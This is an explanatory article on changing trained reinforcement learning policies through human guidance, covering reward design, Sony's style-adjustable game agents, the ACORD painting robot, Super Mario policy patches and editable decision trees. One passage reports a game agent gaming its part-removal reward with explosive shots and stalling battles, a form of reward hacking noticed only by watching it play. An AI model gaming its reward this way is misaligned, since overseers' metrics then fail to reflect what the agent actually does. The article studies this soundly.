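# Methods for incorporating human guidance into a trained reinforcement learning policy

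## What a trained policy is and how a person can change it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation and is usually a neural network. Such policies play video games and move robot arms, and developers of chat models use related methods to adjust how those models answer.

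A policy can be good at its task and still behave in ways that someone wants to change. The coach is the person who guides the policy through ratings, instructions, settings or direct control. An alteration is any resulting change in the trained policy's behaviour, wherever in the system someone makes it.

### The basic terms, on a delivery robot

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from the gate of a housing estate to the front doors. The state is the information the robot has at each moment about where it is, what is in front of it and how full its battery is. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Introduction* of their textbook, use the word in this loose sense, for any information available to the agent. An action is anything the robot can decide to do, such as turning left or stopping. After each action, the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. The designers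 set it at −1 for every second that passes and +100 when the parcel arrives. One trip from gate to door is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode.

At the gate the robot can cross the courtyard, which takes 40 seconds and leads between benches where residents have to pull in their feet. Or it can go round by the service road, which takes 60. The courtyard trip has a return of 100 − 40 = 60 and the road trip a return of 40. (Many systems also discount later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a reward one minute away counts for about 55 per cent of its face value. The example leaves this out.)

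Say that training has produced a policy that takes the courtyard nine times in ten. The value of a state is the return to expect from there on under the policy, so the value at the gate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes it as

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

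where V(s) is the value of state s and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The courtyard has an advantage of 60 − 58 = +2 and the road one of 40 − 58 = −18. These figures belong to the policy as much as to the routes. Under a policy that always took the road, the courtyard would have an advantage of +20; under one that always took the courtyard, it would have none at all.

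### Why a policy that scores well may need changing

The robot does well as measured by its reward, but the reward has no term for the people on the benches. People often care how a task is done, yet *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, advises designers to use the reward to express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

The designers can add the missing term to the reward. With a penalty of 30 for crossing the courtyard, that route has a return of 30 and the road has a return of 40, so the road becomes the better route. But a policy that has already finished training won't change until someone trains it again with the new reward. The new reward may also be wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake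 with what they believe will help them get it. They construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture produces very poor results under the true reward. The robot's designers could make this mistake by adding a bonus for every metre driven on the service road, because driving there disturbs nobody. If the bonus were large enough, the policy with the highest return would drive up and down the road and never deliver anything.

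Even a carefully designed reward has to reflect somebody's preferences, and people's preferences differ. The resident on the bench wants the robot to take the long way round, while the neighbour waiting for a hot meal may not. The simulated deliveries in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) involve a similar trade-off. The robot can drive over a residential lawn but should keep off it where possible, without choosing a route it cannot get through. The benchmark measures successful deliveries and metres driven on grass separately, which makes sense because a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

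The world may also differ from the training environment. For example, scaffolding may go up in the courtyard, or the estate may change its gates. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes the same problem for cars, where traffic that unfolds differently than in training can push a vehicle into states for which the data are sparse and contain few examples of recovery.

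### Inputs, parameters and outputs

An alteration can act on what goes into the policy, on the policy itself, or on what comes out.

To let users change the robot's behaviour through its network's inputs, the designers could add one extra number, a quietness dial from 0 to 1. They would train the network at many dial settings, with a courtyard penalty that increases with the setting. Any user could then turn the dial and change the robot's behaviour immediately, without further training. But the designers have to think of the dial before training, because a network trained without such an input can't be expected to respond to it sensibly.

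The parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, often millions or billions of them. Changing them through further training can produce behaviour that nobody planned for when the policy was first trained. It can also change how the policy behaves in any situation.

A person can change a policy's behavior while keeping its parameters frozen, by modifying the actions it proposes. For the robot, a hand-written rule might replace "enter the courtyard" with "take the road" between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Alternatively, a second, trained component can compute a residual correction, which is an adjustment to the proposed action.

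Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, intervene on the policy's output in a different way. They work with simulated robot arms controlled by networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. A small separate network uses the frozen policy's internal activations to estimate the probability that the current attempt will fail. When that probability exceeds a threshold, a controller pauses the policy, reverses the arm's recent motion and lets the policy try again. The correction comes from an automated criterion rather than a person.

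Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, classify methods differently because they survey agents that are still learning. They describe four places where advice can enter: the reward, the value function, the policy or the decision. Once a policy's training is over, changing the reward or the value estimates has an effect only if training resumes, which then changes the parameters. Advice at the decision overrides or biases the chosen action and can leave the network unchanged.

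### What a coach can supply

A person can give a rating with one press of a button. Najar and Chetouani list several forms of rating, including a number between −1 and 1, a plain "correct" or "wrong", and a ranking of recorded attempts. If a resident presses thumbs-down as the robot rattles past the benches, they could be objecting to the route, the speed or the noise, and the press doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. The engineer can treat the press as a reward, which counts towards the return and so also affects how the earlier decisions that led into the courtyard are valued, or as a judgement of the latest action's value, which applies only to that action.

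A suggested action supplies some of the missing information. The coach can give it beforehand, as an instruction ("take the road"), or afterwards, as a correction ("you should have taken the road"). Either way, the coach has to know a good action, which is harder than recognising a bad one.

In a takeover, the coach temporarily controls the agent in place of its policy. If someone steers the robot out from between the benches by remote control, the recording pairs each state with the person's action. The policy led the robot into these states. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, count this as a main strength of teaching during execution, because feedback on the learner's own path reduces the mismatch between the situations in the data and those the learner meets. If an expert drove every trip from the gate by the service road, the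 data would not show how to get out of the courtyard. They also warn that human teachers are inconsistent and make mistakes.

Settings, such as the quietness dial, express a standing preference, so a person can use them before anything goes wrong. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents in video games. People can also use language to state conditions that no dial covers ("keep away from the benches when people are sitting there"), but something has to translate the sentence into a form the policy can use. Engineers can fix the meaning of each phrase in advance or have the system learn it.

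The same kind of human signal can lead to changes in different parts of the system. An engineer could use a hundred thumbs-down ratings to retrain the network, or could respond to them by writing the daytime rule and leaving the network unchanged.

### Why a local change can have distant effects

The residents want to change only the robot's choice at the gate. But the parameters that produce this choice also help to produce its behaviour at kerbs, at doors and around dogs, so training that makes the robot more likely to choose the road changes other outputs too. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul et al., 2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of all states. This shows that an update can affect many states beyond those used to compute it. However, those agents were still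 learning, so the figure does not carry over directly to the careful adjustment of a finished policy.

When such interference destroys a skill, researchers call it forgetting. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) explains how this happens even when the new task requires the old skill. For example, suppose a robot arm that can pick up an object but cannot open a drawer is trained to fetch the object from a closed drawer. At first it cannot open the drawer, so all its new experience is with the drawer. The updates overwrite the parameters it relied on to pick up objects, and by the time it learns to open the drawer, it can no longer pick anything up.

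The test used a chain of four simulated tasks, and the policy had already mastered the last two. Ordinary further training did about as well as training from scratch. With an added penalty for departing from the old policy's actions on a stored sample of old states, the robot arm completed the whole chain in 80 per cent of attempts.

Forgetting can be severe on physical robots. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on human demonstrations of five tasks, one task after another. Policies trained separately on each task averaged 86.9 out of 100. The policy trained in sequence averaged 31.4, scoring 85 on the last task and zero on the second. Mixing stored examples of earlier tasks into the training raised the average to 97.2.

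*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results from simulation. Zhu and colleagues object that simulated tasks are too similar to one another, and that the models may have already been trained on some of them. The size of the loss probably depends on the case, so it has to be measured.

Distribution shift is a separate mechanism in which the policy meets a different mix of situations from the one it trained on. It needs no change to the parameters. The delivery robot used the service road on one trip in ten, so it has little experience of reversing vans. If a person sends it that way every time, its rare mistakes there become common. A mistake can also lead to even less familiar situations. Landeg and Tambe note that a robot that drops an object enters a state that its training data, mostly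 successful demonstrations, barely cover. Extra time hardly helps, as doubling the time limit on a set of long tasks raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

So freezing the policy protects it only partly. The network keeps what it learned, but the daytime rule at the gate still sends the robot onto a road where it has little experience.

### Repair rate and retention rate

To find out whether a change was worth making, one has to test the baseline policy and the candidate policy in the same situations. The baseline is the policy now in use, and the candidate is the altered version, not yet accepted as its replacement. The repair rate is the candidate's success rate in situations where the baseline failed, and the retention rate is its success rate in situations where the baseline succeeded. Guan and Li report both rates for a driving model.

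Suppose the estate tests the robot on 1,000 trips. The baseline fails on 50 of them, disturbing people in the courtyard on 40 and getting stuck at a kerb on 10. The retrained candidate never disturbs anyone.

| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Baseline succeeded | 893 | 57 | 950 |
| Total | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The repair rate is 40/50, or 80 per cent, and the failure that people complained about is gone. The retention rate is 893/950, or 94 per cent. Total failures have risen from 50 to 67 despite these high rates, because the candidate has 57 regressions, which are trips that the baseline completed and the candidate fails.

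Landeg and Tambe give a general formula for the change in success rate, cF − bS, where S and F are the baseline's shares of successes and failures, c is the fraction of failures recovered, and b is the fraction of successes disrupted. Here c is the repair rate and b is one minus the retention rate, so the change is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.06 × 0.95 = −0.017, a loss of 1.7 percentage points. With the same repair rate, the candidate would have needed a retention rate of about 95.8 per cent to break even.

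Disruptions are harder to offset when the baseline is better. One of the policies that Landeg and Tambe tested had 124 successes for every failure on one group of tasks, so disrupting just 1 per cent of those successes would have outweighed the repair of every failure. A test set with a disproportionate number of known failures also makes the candidate look better than it is. If the baseline had failed half the trips in the estate's test, the same two rates would have produced a gain of 37 points.

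Neither rate distinguishes a rattled bench from a collision. Chance also matters, since an unchanged policy may succeed on a second try at a task it failed before. An acceptance test, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the candidate replaces the baseline, has to allow for chance.

### Four questions about any alteration

The same questions apply to a game agent, a robot and a chat model:

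- What does the person supply?
- Which part of the system changes?
- How do the developers check the changed behaviour before they adopt it?
- What did the change damage?

Landeg and Tambe's backtracking controller needs no human input while the robot works. Its failure detector learned from a record of which earlier attempts had succeeded. The controller changes only the policy's outputs. Landeg and Tambe chose its settings using three random seeds on the long tasks, then tested them on two new seeds. On the new seeds, the success rate of SmolVLA, the smallest of their three policies, rose by 7.2 percentage points, close to the 7.4-point gain over all five. On a group of shorter tasks, where SmolVLA had already succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time, the same settings lowered its success rate by 0.2 points.

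## Sony's game agents, whose style a user sets while they play

Capobianco and colleagues at Sony AI built controls, similar to the delivery robot's quietness dial, for agents in two PlayStation games and for a simulated walking figure. In the action game *Horizon Forbidden West*, the agent controls Aloy, a hunter who fights large machines. In *Gran Turismo 7*, it drives racing cars.

The user chooses a setting, such as "fight with traps", and can change it during the fight. This changes only the network's input, so returning the setting to zero restores the default behaviour.

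### A reward with adjustable parts

During training the agent receives the reward

r = r_task + Σ θ_i r_style,i

The task reward is the same in every battle. Each style reward measures one way of fighting, for example the damage done with melee attacks, and is multiplied by a weight θ_i. A positive weight encourages the style, a negative one discourages it, and zero means no preference. The *Horizon* agent has 18 such weights. Its task reward gives 0.03 for each point of damage to the enemy, deducts 500 if Aloy dies or leaves the combat area, and includes small penalties for things like letting the enemy go off screen. It has no separate term for winning.

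Capobianco and colleagues give the network the weights θ as an input, along with the positions, health and ammunition counts from the game engine, because training with a single fixed θ would produce only one style. They also give θ to the critic, a second network that estimates the value of actions during training, because an action's value depends on these weights. For example, laying a trap is worth much more when the user has asked for traps.

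Suppose a win is worth 1, there is one style weight θ, and the agent can choose between two plans. Plan A wins with probability 0.95 and earns a style reward of 0.2. Plan B wins with probability 0.6 and earns 0.9. The expected returns are

A: 0.95 + 0.2θ

B: 0.6 + 0.9θ

Plan B is better when 0.7θ is greater than 0.35, that is, when θ exceeds 0.5. Turning the dial from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore changes nothing, but turning it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the win rate by 35 percentage points. A real agent has many more plans, so the change will usually be more gradual, but the user still can't tell from the number on the dial how much a setting lowers the win rate.

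Some compromises are also out of reach. Add a plan C that wins with probability 0.75 and earns a style reward of 0.5:

| θ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

Plan C never has the highest return of the three, so an agent that maximises its return never uses it, even though many users might like it best. Plan C would have to win more than 80 per cent of the time before the agent chose it at any setting.

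### Training one agent on many styles

At the start of each training battle, the program draws a value of θ and keeps it until the battle ends. In 87 per cent of battles, it picks one style at random, draws that style's weight from its permitted range and sets the other 17 to zero. In 10 per cent, it draws all 18 weights independently. In the remaining 3 per cent, every weight is zero, which trains the default style.

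When the team drew all the weights independently in every training battle, performance fell sharply in tests against the two hardest enemies. Many styles were then active at once in training, some of them contradictory, while each test used only one. More surprisingly, performance also fell when the agent practised a style only at the exact weight used in the test, rather than at many different weights.

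The program also reuses old experience under new weights. It stores each moment of play as a record of the situation, the action and what followed. The value of θ affects which action the agent chooses, but not what an arrow does to a machine once Aloy has fired it. The program can therefore calculate the reward that moment would have earned under a different θ. Each time it trains on a stored moment, it also trains on four copies relabelled with newly drawn weights.

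In the example, suppose the agent follows plan B at θ = 0.8, wins and earns its style reward of 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Relabelled with θ = 0.1, the same battle has a return of 1.09. Battles lost with plan B get new labels too, and over many battles the plan's average return at θ = 0.1 comes to 0.69, against 0.97 for plan A. So battles fought at a high setting help to teach the agent what to do at a low one. (In practice the program relabels single moments rather than whole battles, and the critic estimates the rest of the return under the new weights.)

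Without relabelling, the win rate and adherence to the requested style dropped significantly against the two hardest enemies. One relabelled copy was better than none but gave a lower win rate than four did. The *Gran Turismo* and walking agents did not use this technique.

Relabelling can't replace experience that the agent never had. For example, an agent that has never swung a spear has no spear attacks to relabel. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version in which the agent always acts for one main objective and learns about the others only from relabelled records. They used three simulated bodies and varied the running speed, standing height and penalty on effort. Average performance on the alternative objectives was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained on the main objective alone. The relabelling agent's performance declined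 as the requested objective moved further from the main one. Sony's agents have less of this problem because they also play under the different styles during training.

### 57,000 battles in *Horizon Forbidden West*

Capobianco and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting points. They tested each policy with 20 styles against 19 kinds of enemy in three locations. Each combination was fought ten times, for 57,000 battles in total. Two of the styles need no style reward of their own. One is the default, with every weight at zero. The other puts a negative weight on the Skykiller, a spike-throwing weapon that does most of the damage in the default style. For the other 18 styles, they set the relevant weight to about 95 per cent of its maximum.

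The team scored how closely the agent followed the requested style on a scale from 0 to 1. For most styles, the score is the share of damage that came from the requested kind of attack. The six styles that each call for a particular weapon scored between 0.98 and 1.00, and melee scored 0.90. The seven elemental styles, which reward damage while the enemy is burning, frozen or in a similar state, ranged from 0.41 for shock to 0.85 for frost.

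The default style won 99.8 per cent of its battles. Discouraging the Skykiller lowered this only to 97 per cent, so the agent could still win without its main weapon. Requesting melee lowered the win rate the most, to 83 per cent. Because the default style wins almost every battle, nearly all of the melee losses are regressions, and the retention rate is about 84 per cent.

These results are for settings near the maximum. For six styles, the team also varied the weight across its range and plotted the win rate against the style score. Along the melee curve, the win rate falls from close to 1.0 to 0.4, which is far below the 0.83 in the main evaluation. Capobianco and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is clear enough that the melee style lowers the win rate, but I would be wary of any single figure for the size of the drop.

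The averages also hide large differences between enemies. The agent won all 1,140 recorded battles against the Lancehorn, one of the weaker machines, but only 656 of 1,141 against the Slaughterspine.

The three remaining styles reward removing parts from the enemy, such as its canisters or its weapons. The style score is the share of the relevant parts that Aloy removes. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, and the agent removed about twice as many parts as under other requests. However, the reward counted a part as removed whether Aloy detached or destroyed it, and the agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosive ammunition, which often takes off several parts at once. Capobianco and colleagues call this a crude strategy. Someone had to look at how the agent was fighting to notice it, because the style score counts parts in the same way as the reward.

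The part rewards probably had another side effect. The agent never lost to the Burrower, the weakest machine, but 57 of 1,140 battles reached the 20-minute time limit. Capobianco and colleagues say the agent chases the Burrower around looking for the perfect shot because removing parts is worth much more than the health of such a small enemy.

A request also leaves much of the agent's behavior unspecified. The five policies used different combinations of weapons and ammunition to meet the same elemental requests, so a developer who retrains the agent with the same rewards may get one that fights noticeably differently at the same settings.

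### Specialists, quick changes and unfamiliar enemies

An agent with 18 dials might be worse at each style than an agent trained for that style alone. To test this, the team trained specialists for five styles, choosing three with relatively low win rates and two with low style scores.

| Requested style | Style score: adjustable agent | Style score: specialist | Win rate: adjustable agent | Win rate: specialist |
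|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Canister removal | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Adjustability lowered the win rate by about three percentage points on the first three styles. The shock specialist followed its style more closely than the adjustable agent but won much less often, so it may have settled on a different trade-off between style and winning. The canister specialist did worse on both measures. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising the other styles gives the network better internal representations or leads the agent to explore more.

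Other research gives some support to the first explanation. Nauman and colleagues found that learning from alternative rewards improved performance on the main objective by around 10 per cent across 23 simulated control tasks, without the agent gathering extra experience. The benefit disappeared when they used a much smaller critic, so it seems to depend on the critic having enough capacity to learn the additional rewards.

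To measure how fast the agent responds, the team changed the requested weapon when the enemy's health fell below half. The agent selected the new weapon after an average of 3.5 decisions across all pairs of weapons and all enemies, which takes about 0.7 seconds at five decisions a second. The win rate and the style score both stayed close to 1. The agent managed this switch even though θ never changed during a training battle. But the systematic test covered only the six weapon styles, which are the ones the agent follows most reliably.

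The agent also won most of its battles against three kinds of machine that were absent from training: 89 per cent against the Stormbird, 88 per cent against the Tremortusk and 95 per cent against the Dreadwing, which flies, unlike any of the 19 training enemies. Its style scores were between 0.71 and 0.77.

The agent won far less often against pairs of enemies. Its win rate fell from 75 per cent against one Thunderjaw to 23 per cent against two, and from 93 to 33 per cent for the Specter Prime. Its style scores fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.69 and from 0.79 to 0.74 respectively. The agent kept fighting in the requested style while losing most of its battles, so following the style setting is a poor sign that it can handle the situation.

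Training almost never combined exactly two styles, so requests for a weapon together with an element were also new to the agent. The requested weapon did more damage than any other weapon in 15 of 16 such combinations, and the requested element did more damage than any other element in 12.

### Tyres, fuel and collisions in *Gran Turismo*

In a long race, a driver who spares the tyres or the fuel can stay out longer before a pit stop. The team added penalties for tyre wear and fuel consumption and let the user set their weights. At the highest settings, the car could run up to 60 per cent longer before stopping, but each lap took two to three seconds more.

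Whether this is worthwhile depends on the race. Suppose a car normally has to stop after 10 laps. In a 16-lap race, maximum saving would avoid the stop but add 32 to 48 seconds in slower laps, so it is worthwhile only if a stop takes longer than that. In a 12-lap race, the car has to go only 20 per cent further without stopping, so a milder setting would do. This is a good reason to make the dial continuous and to let someone who knows the length of the race set it.

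A different control sets how much room the agent leaves around other cars, up to two metres lengthwise and one metre sideways. The agent receives a penalty whenever it comes closer than the chosen margin. In five-car races, smaller sideways margins helped agents starting at the back to gain places and agents starting at the front to keep them. The smaller margins also led to more collisions.

### Testing the settings before anyone uses them

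All of these settings are available once training ends, so developers can measure the trade-off before anyone uses the dial. They could show users the expected win rate beside it, or remove the part of its range where the agent loses too often. Capobianco and colleagues present their curves as a guide for choosing a weight and leave the choice to the user.

Combinations of styles are much harder to test than single styles. Testing ten levels of each of the 18 *Horizon* weights, one style at a time, takes 180 settings, while testing ten levels of every pair takes 15,300. Capobianco and colleagues warn that an agent may learn well for one setting and generalise poorly to another, and that control is reliable only within the ranges used in training. Users also cannot adjust a style for which nobody defined a reward.

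The method also allows harmful settings. If a user asks for a small margin, the racing agent will drive with one, even if that leads to collisions. By contrast, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let users of a simulated car weight comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness, but not alter a core reward that penalises collisions, speeding and leaving the road. More weight on comfort made the driving smoother, and more weight on aggressiveness made it jerkier. The researchers report that the car still avoided collisions and completed its routes as the preferences changed.

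A fixed penalty discourages harm but doesn't rule it out. If plan B also causes a collision one time in ten, and each collision carries a penalty of 2, B's expected return falls by 0.2 and the agent switches from A to B at θ ≈ 0.79 instead of 0.5. If θ can go no higher than 1, the penalty has to exceed 3.5 to keep the agent from ever choosing B, or 7 if collisions are half as frequent. To choose a large enough penalty, designers need a fair idea of how much the dangerous plan gains and how often it goes wrong.

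### ACORD, a painting robot with human users

Scripts made all the requests in Sony's tests, so the tests don't show how well people can use such controls. Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested a similar idea with users in *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*. Their robot arm traced a heart or a house with a brush while the user moved two sliders, one for the height of the brush and one for its angle. Lowering the brush presses it harder against the paper and widens the stroke.

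Their algorithm, ACORD, doesn't need a separate style reward for each setting. The designers name a feature, such as brush height, and a small network called a discriminator learns to predict the slider's position from it. The agent gets a larger reward when the prediction is closer, according to −log |prediction − slider position|. With the slider at 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 gives a reward of about 2.3 and a prediction of 0.3 gives about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). The agent therefore learns to vary the feature with the slider position. Training also encourages the discriminator's predictions to cover a wide range.

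The agent receives this reward only while it makes progress on the task. If it fails or moves away from the next point on the outline, it gets a penalty instead. Unlike Sony's weighted sum, this method doesn't let a user trade immediate progress for more style. The agent can still fail, though. In a separate simulation with a two-legged walker, it avoided crashing about 94 per cent of the time as the settings varied. Sheidlower and colleagues also changed the slider positions during training episodes, so the agent practised responding to a change, which Sony's agents never did.

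The study analysed results from 23 people, each of whom painted under three conditions. In one, they used ACORD's sliders. In another, they picked one of six fixed styles before the robot began. In the third, they steered the brush's height and angle with a hand controller while software assisted them. Afterwards, 82 per cent agreed that ACORD gave them control over the robot, compared with 73 per cent for the hand controller and 30 per cent for the fixed styles. ACORD was preferred to the fixed styles by 83 per cent of people, but the study found no clear preference between ACORD and the hand controller.

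Users found the fixed styles much less mentally demanding than the methods that gave them more control. The fixed styles also traced the shapes most consistently after the researchers shifted and rotated each painting to best fit the outline. ACORD came second overall, ahead of the hand controller, although the hand controller did better on the house. Without that realignment, the fixed styles covered the outline worst, probably because the bristles dragged and the paint landed slightly off the line. People using a slider or a controller could compensate for this error, which the trained policy kept repeating.

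Some users of the hand controller also discovered that they could make polka dots by lifting the brush and letting the software lower it again. Nobody had planned for this, and the users had been told to trace the shape. Sheidlower and colleagues list the need to choose the adjustable features in advance as a limitation, and add that avoiding task failure may not be enough where safety is critical. A user who wants to change a policy for a situation nobody foresaw needs a different tool, such as the patch that one user applied to a Super Mario agent.

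## A user's patch to a Super Mario agent, and how a patch can be tested

A slider can adjust only the behaviour its designer planned to make adjustable. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), Arzate Cruz and Igarashi let users correct whatever they notice while watching a trained agent play *Super Mario Bros.* Each correction, which they call a policy patch, replaces the agent's behaviour in some states and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged.

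### One repair, from question to patch

The program describes each state with a few variables, such as the horizontal and vertical distance to an enemy, each of which has a few coded values. Users can ask why the agent took one action or didn't take another, and the program answers by filling in a sentence template.

The paper's poster shows one repair. Mario runs right while an enemy is at horizontal distance "b3". According to the explanation, running is safe because of that distance and because a certain box contains only air, and the goal is to progress through the level. When the user asks why the agent didn't choose NeutralJump, the answer is that jumping is worse in the long run and that Mario is "more likely to die if I don't perform action RunRight".

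The user then writes a correction in the same template. They specify the features that matter (the enemy is at vertical distance b2 and horizontal distance b3), a better action (NeutralJump) and a goal (kill an enemy), none of which a thumbs-down would provide.

The program builds a small practice environment from this description, and the agent trains there on the user's goal. The user has named only one action, but reaching a goal may take several, so the agent also explores by sometimes trying actions other than the one it currently rates best. Practice stops after three successes or a set number of failures. The new policy then replaces the old one in every state that matches the description. A patch takes 5 to 30 seconds, so a user can try one, watch the result and try another.

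Three successes are weak evidence that a patch works. An action that works only half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding on all of its first three tries, and a higher chance of reaching three successes if failures in between are allowed.

After the repair, the poster shows the user asking the opposite question, why Mario didn't run right. The answer is now that running right is worse in the long term and that Mario is more likely to die without the jump. The rules of the game haven't changed, but the policy and its estimates have, and the template reports those estimates. The explanation can therefore help a user understand why the agent acts as it does, but it can't confirm that the patch was a good idea. It also shows a limit of the patch, since the agent would still run right if the enemy's vertical distance had the value "no".

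### What the 13 test users could and couldn't show

Thirteen people tried the system. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi judged the results by whether the agent finished the level and by a survey. They report that users felt comfortable with the explanations, but some could not make every change they wanted because the system offered a limited choice of goals. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi propose letting users define goals around any element on the screen. They also note that patches suit bugs and small adjustments, and that it is difficult to change the agent's behaviour globally this way.

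*Interactive Explanations* reports no test of states outside the repaired cases. Finishing the level is a reasonable check that the agent still works, but it covers only the states Mario encounters on that run. The evidence supports the claim that people without access to the code can diagnose and change an agent's behaviour, but it does not show how often their patches break something.

### A description that is too broad

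This could happen, for example, in an invented version of the game where five variables describe each state: the enemy's distance (four values), its height relative to Mario (three values), whether the enemy has spikes, whether there is a low ceiling, and whether a pit is ahead. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 states.

A user sees Mario run into a soft enemy under an open sky and writes, "When an enemy is three blocks ahead at Mario's height, jump on it." This description fixes two variables and leaves three free, so it matches eight states, but the user has seen only one of them. In four of the eight, the enemy has spikes and landing on it kills Mario. In two others, a low ceiling cuts the jump short and Mario drops in front of the enemy.

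Now suppose that the old and the patched policy each face the same 100 encounters that match the description:

| Situation | Encounters | Old policy survives | Patched policy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft enemy, open sky | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Soft enemy, low ceiling | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Spiked enemy | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 60 |

The patch repairs 20 of the old policy's 23 failures, a repair rate of 87 per cent. But it keeps only 40 of the 77 successes, a retention rate of 52 per cent. The patch looks perfect if the level on the user's screen has only soft enemies and open sky. Practice won't reveal these lost successes if the practice environment has no spikes or ceilings.

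Adding "without spikes and with no low ceiling" would narrow the patch to two states, and it handles both correctly. But the user has to know that spikes and ceilings matter to add that condition. A very cautious user could make the patch too narrow by listing every detail of the scene, so that it doesn't apply when Mario meets the same enemy in front of a pit.

Two patches can conflict when they apply to the same state. Suppose a second patch applies whenever there is a pit ahead. It matches 48 of the 96 states, including four that the first patch also matches, where the two may call for different actions. Testing each patch separately can miss failures that occur when both are applied.

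Even a perfectly described patch can affect what happens in states it doesn't match, because a Mario who stops to jump on one enemy may reach the next from an unfamiliar position. *Local Edits, Global Ripples* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language-model agents that follow written instructions, where editing one part of the instructions can change what the agent does much later in the task. It also describes how edits that help separately can do harm together.

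### Rewriting the whole policy as a decision tree

A person could also read the whole policy and rewrite it, instead of patching one situation at a time. This requires a readable policy, such as a decision tree, which is a series of questions about the state that ends in an action.

Such a tree can learn from a trained neural network. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) let the tree play, record which action the network would have chosen in each state the tree reached, and fit a new tree to all the records so far. They repeat this ten times, with 10,000 steps of play each time, and turn the best tree into a Python program of if-else statements. Experts can edit this program, as Kohler and colleagues do to correct unwanted strategies in Atari games.

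Translating a policy network into an editable program can reduce its performance. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two simulated walking robots. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) allowed trees with up to 1,024 leaves, but the average reward on one of those robots still fell from 3,917 to 1,815. On a simple pole-balancing task, it fell only from 500 to 488. Anyone who converts a policy to edit it should therefore compare the tree with the original network before editing it.

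Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, avoided the translation by training a tree directly with reinforcement learning. Their agent works with a human partner in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver as many soups as they can. They trained trees with 256 end points and then removed the branches that no state could reach, which left a tree with two end points for one kitchen and a tree with three for the other.

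The study had 50 participants in five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens and tried to get the highest score in the last round. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but soups with mixed ingredients earn more.

| Group | Agent | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
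| Human editing | Tree | The person rewrites the tree |
| Automatic editing | Tree | The agent trains for five minutes on a model of the person's play |
| Visible tree | Tree | The person looks at the tree but can't change it |
| Hidden tree | Tree | The person sees nothing of the policy |
| Neural network | Network trained with many different partners | The person sees nothing of the policy |

People in the first group could add or remove questions in the tree, change which of 13 yes-or-no features a question used, and change the actions at the end points or their probabilities. Each action was a whole step, such as "get an onion", and the tree could have up to 16 end points. Editing had no time limit.

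Editing raised scores in Optional Collaboration. In the last round, people who rewrote the tree scored significantly higher than people who could only look at it, and their scores rose significantly over the four rounds. Practice by the human players probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because scores also rose in the automatic-editing group but didn't improve significantly in the groups with unchanging agents. Seeing the tree without editing it made no measurable difference compared with having it hidden.

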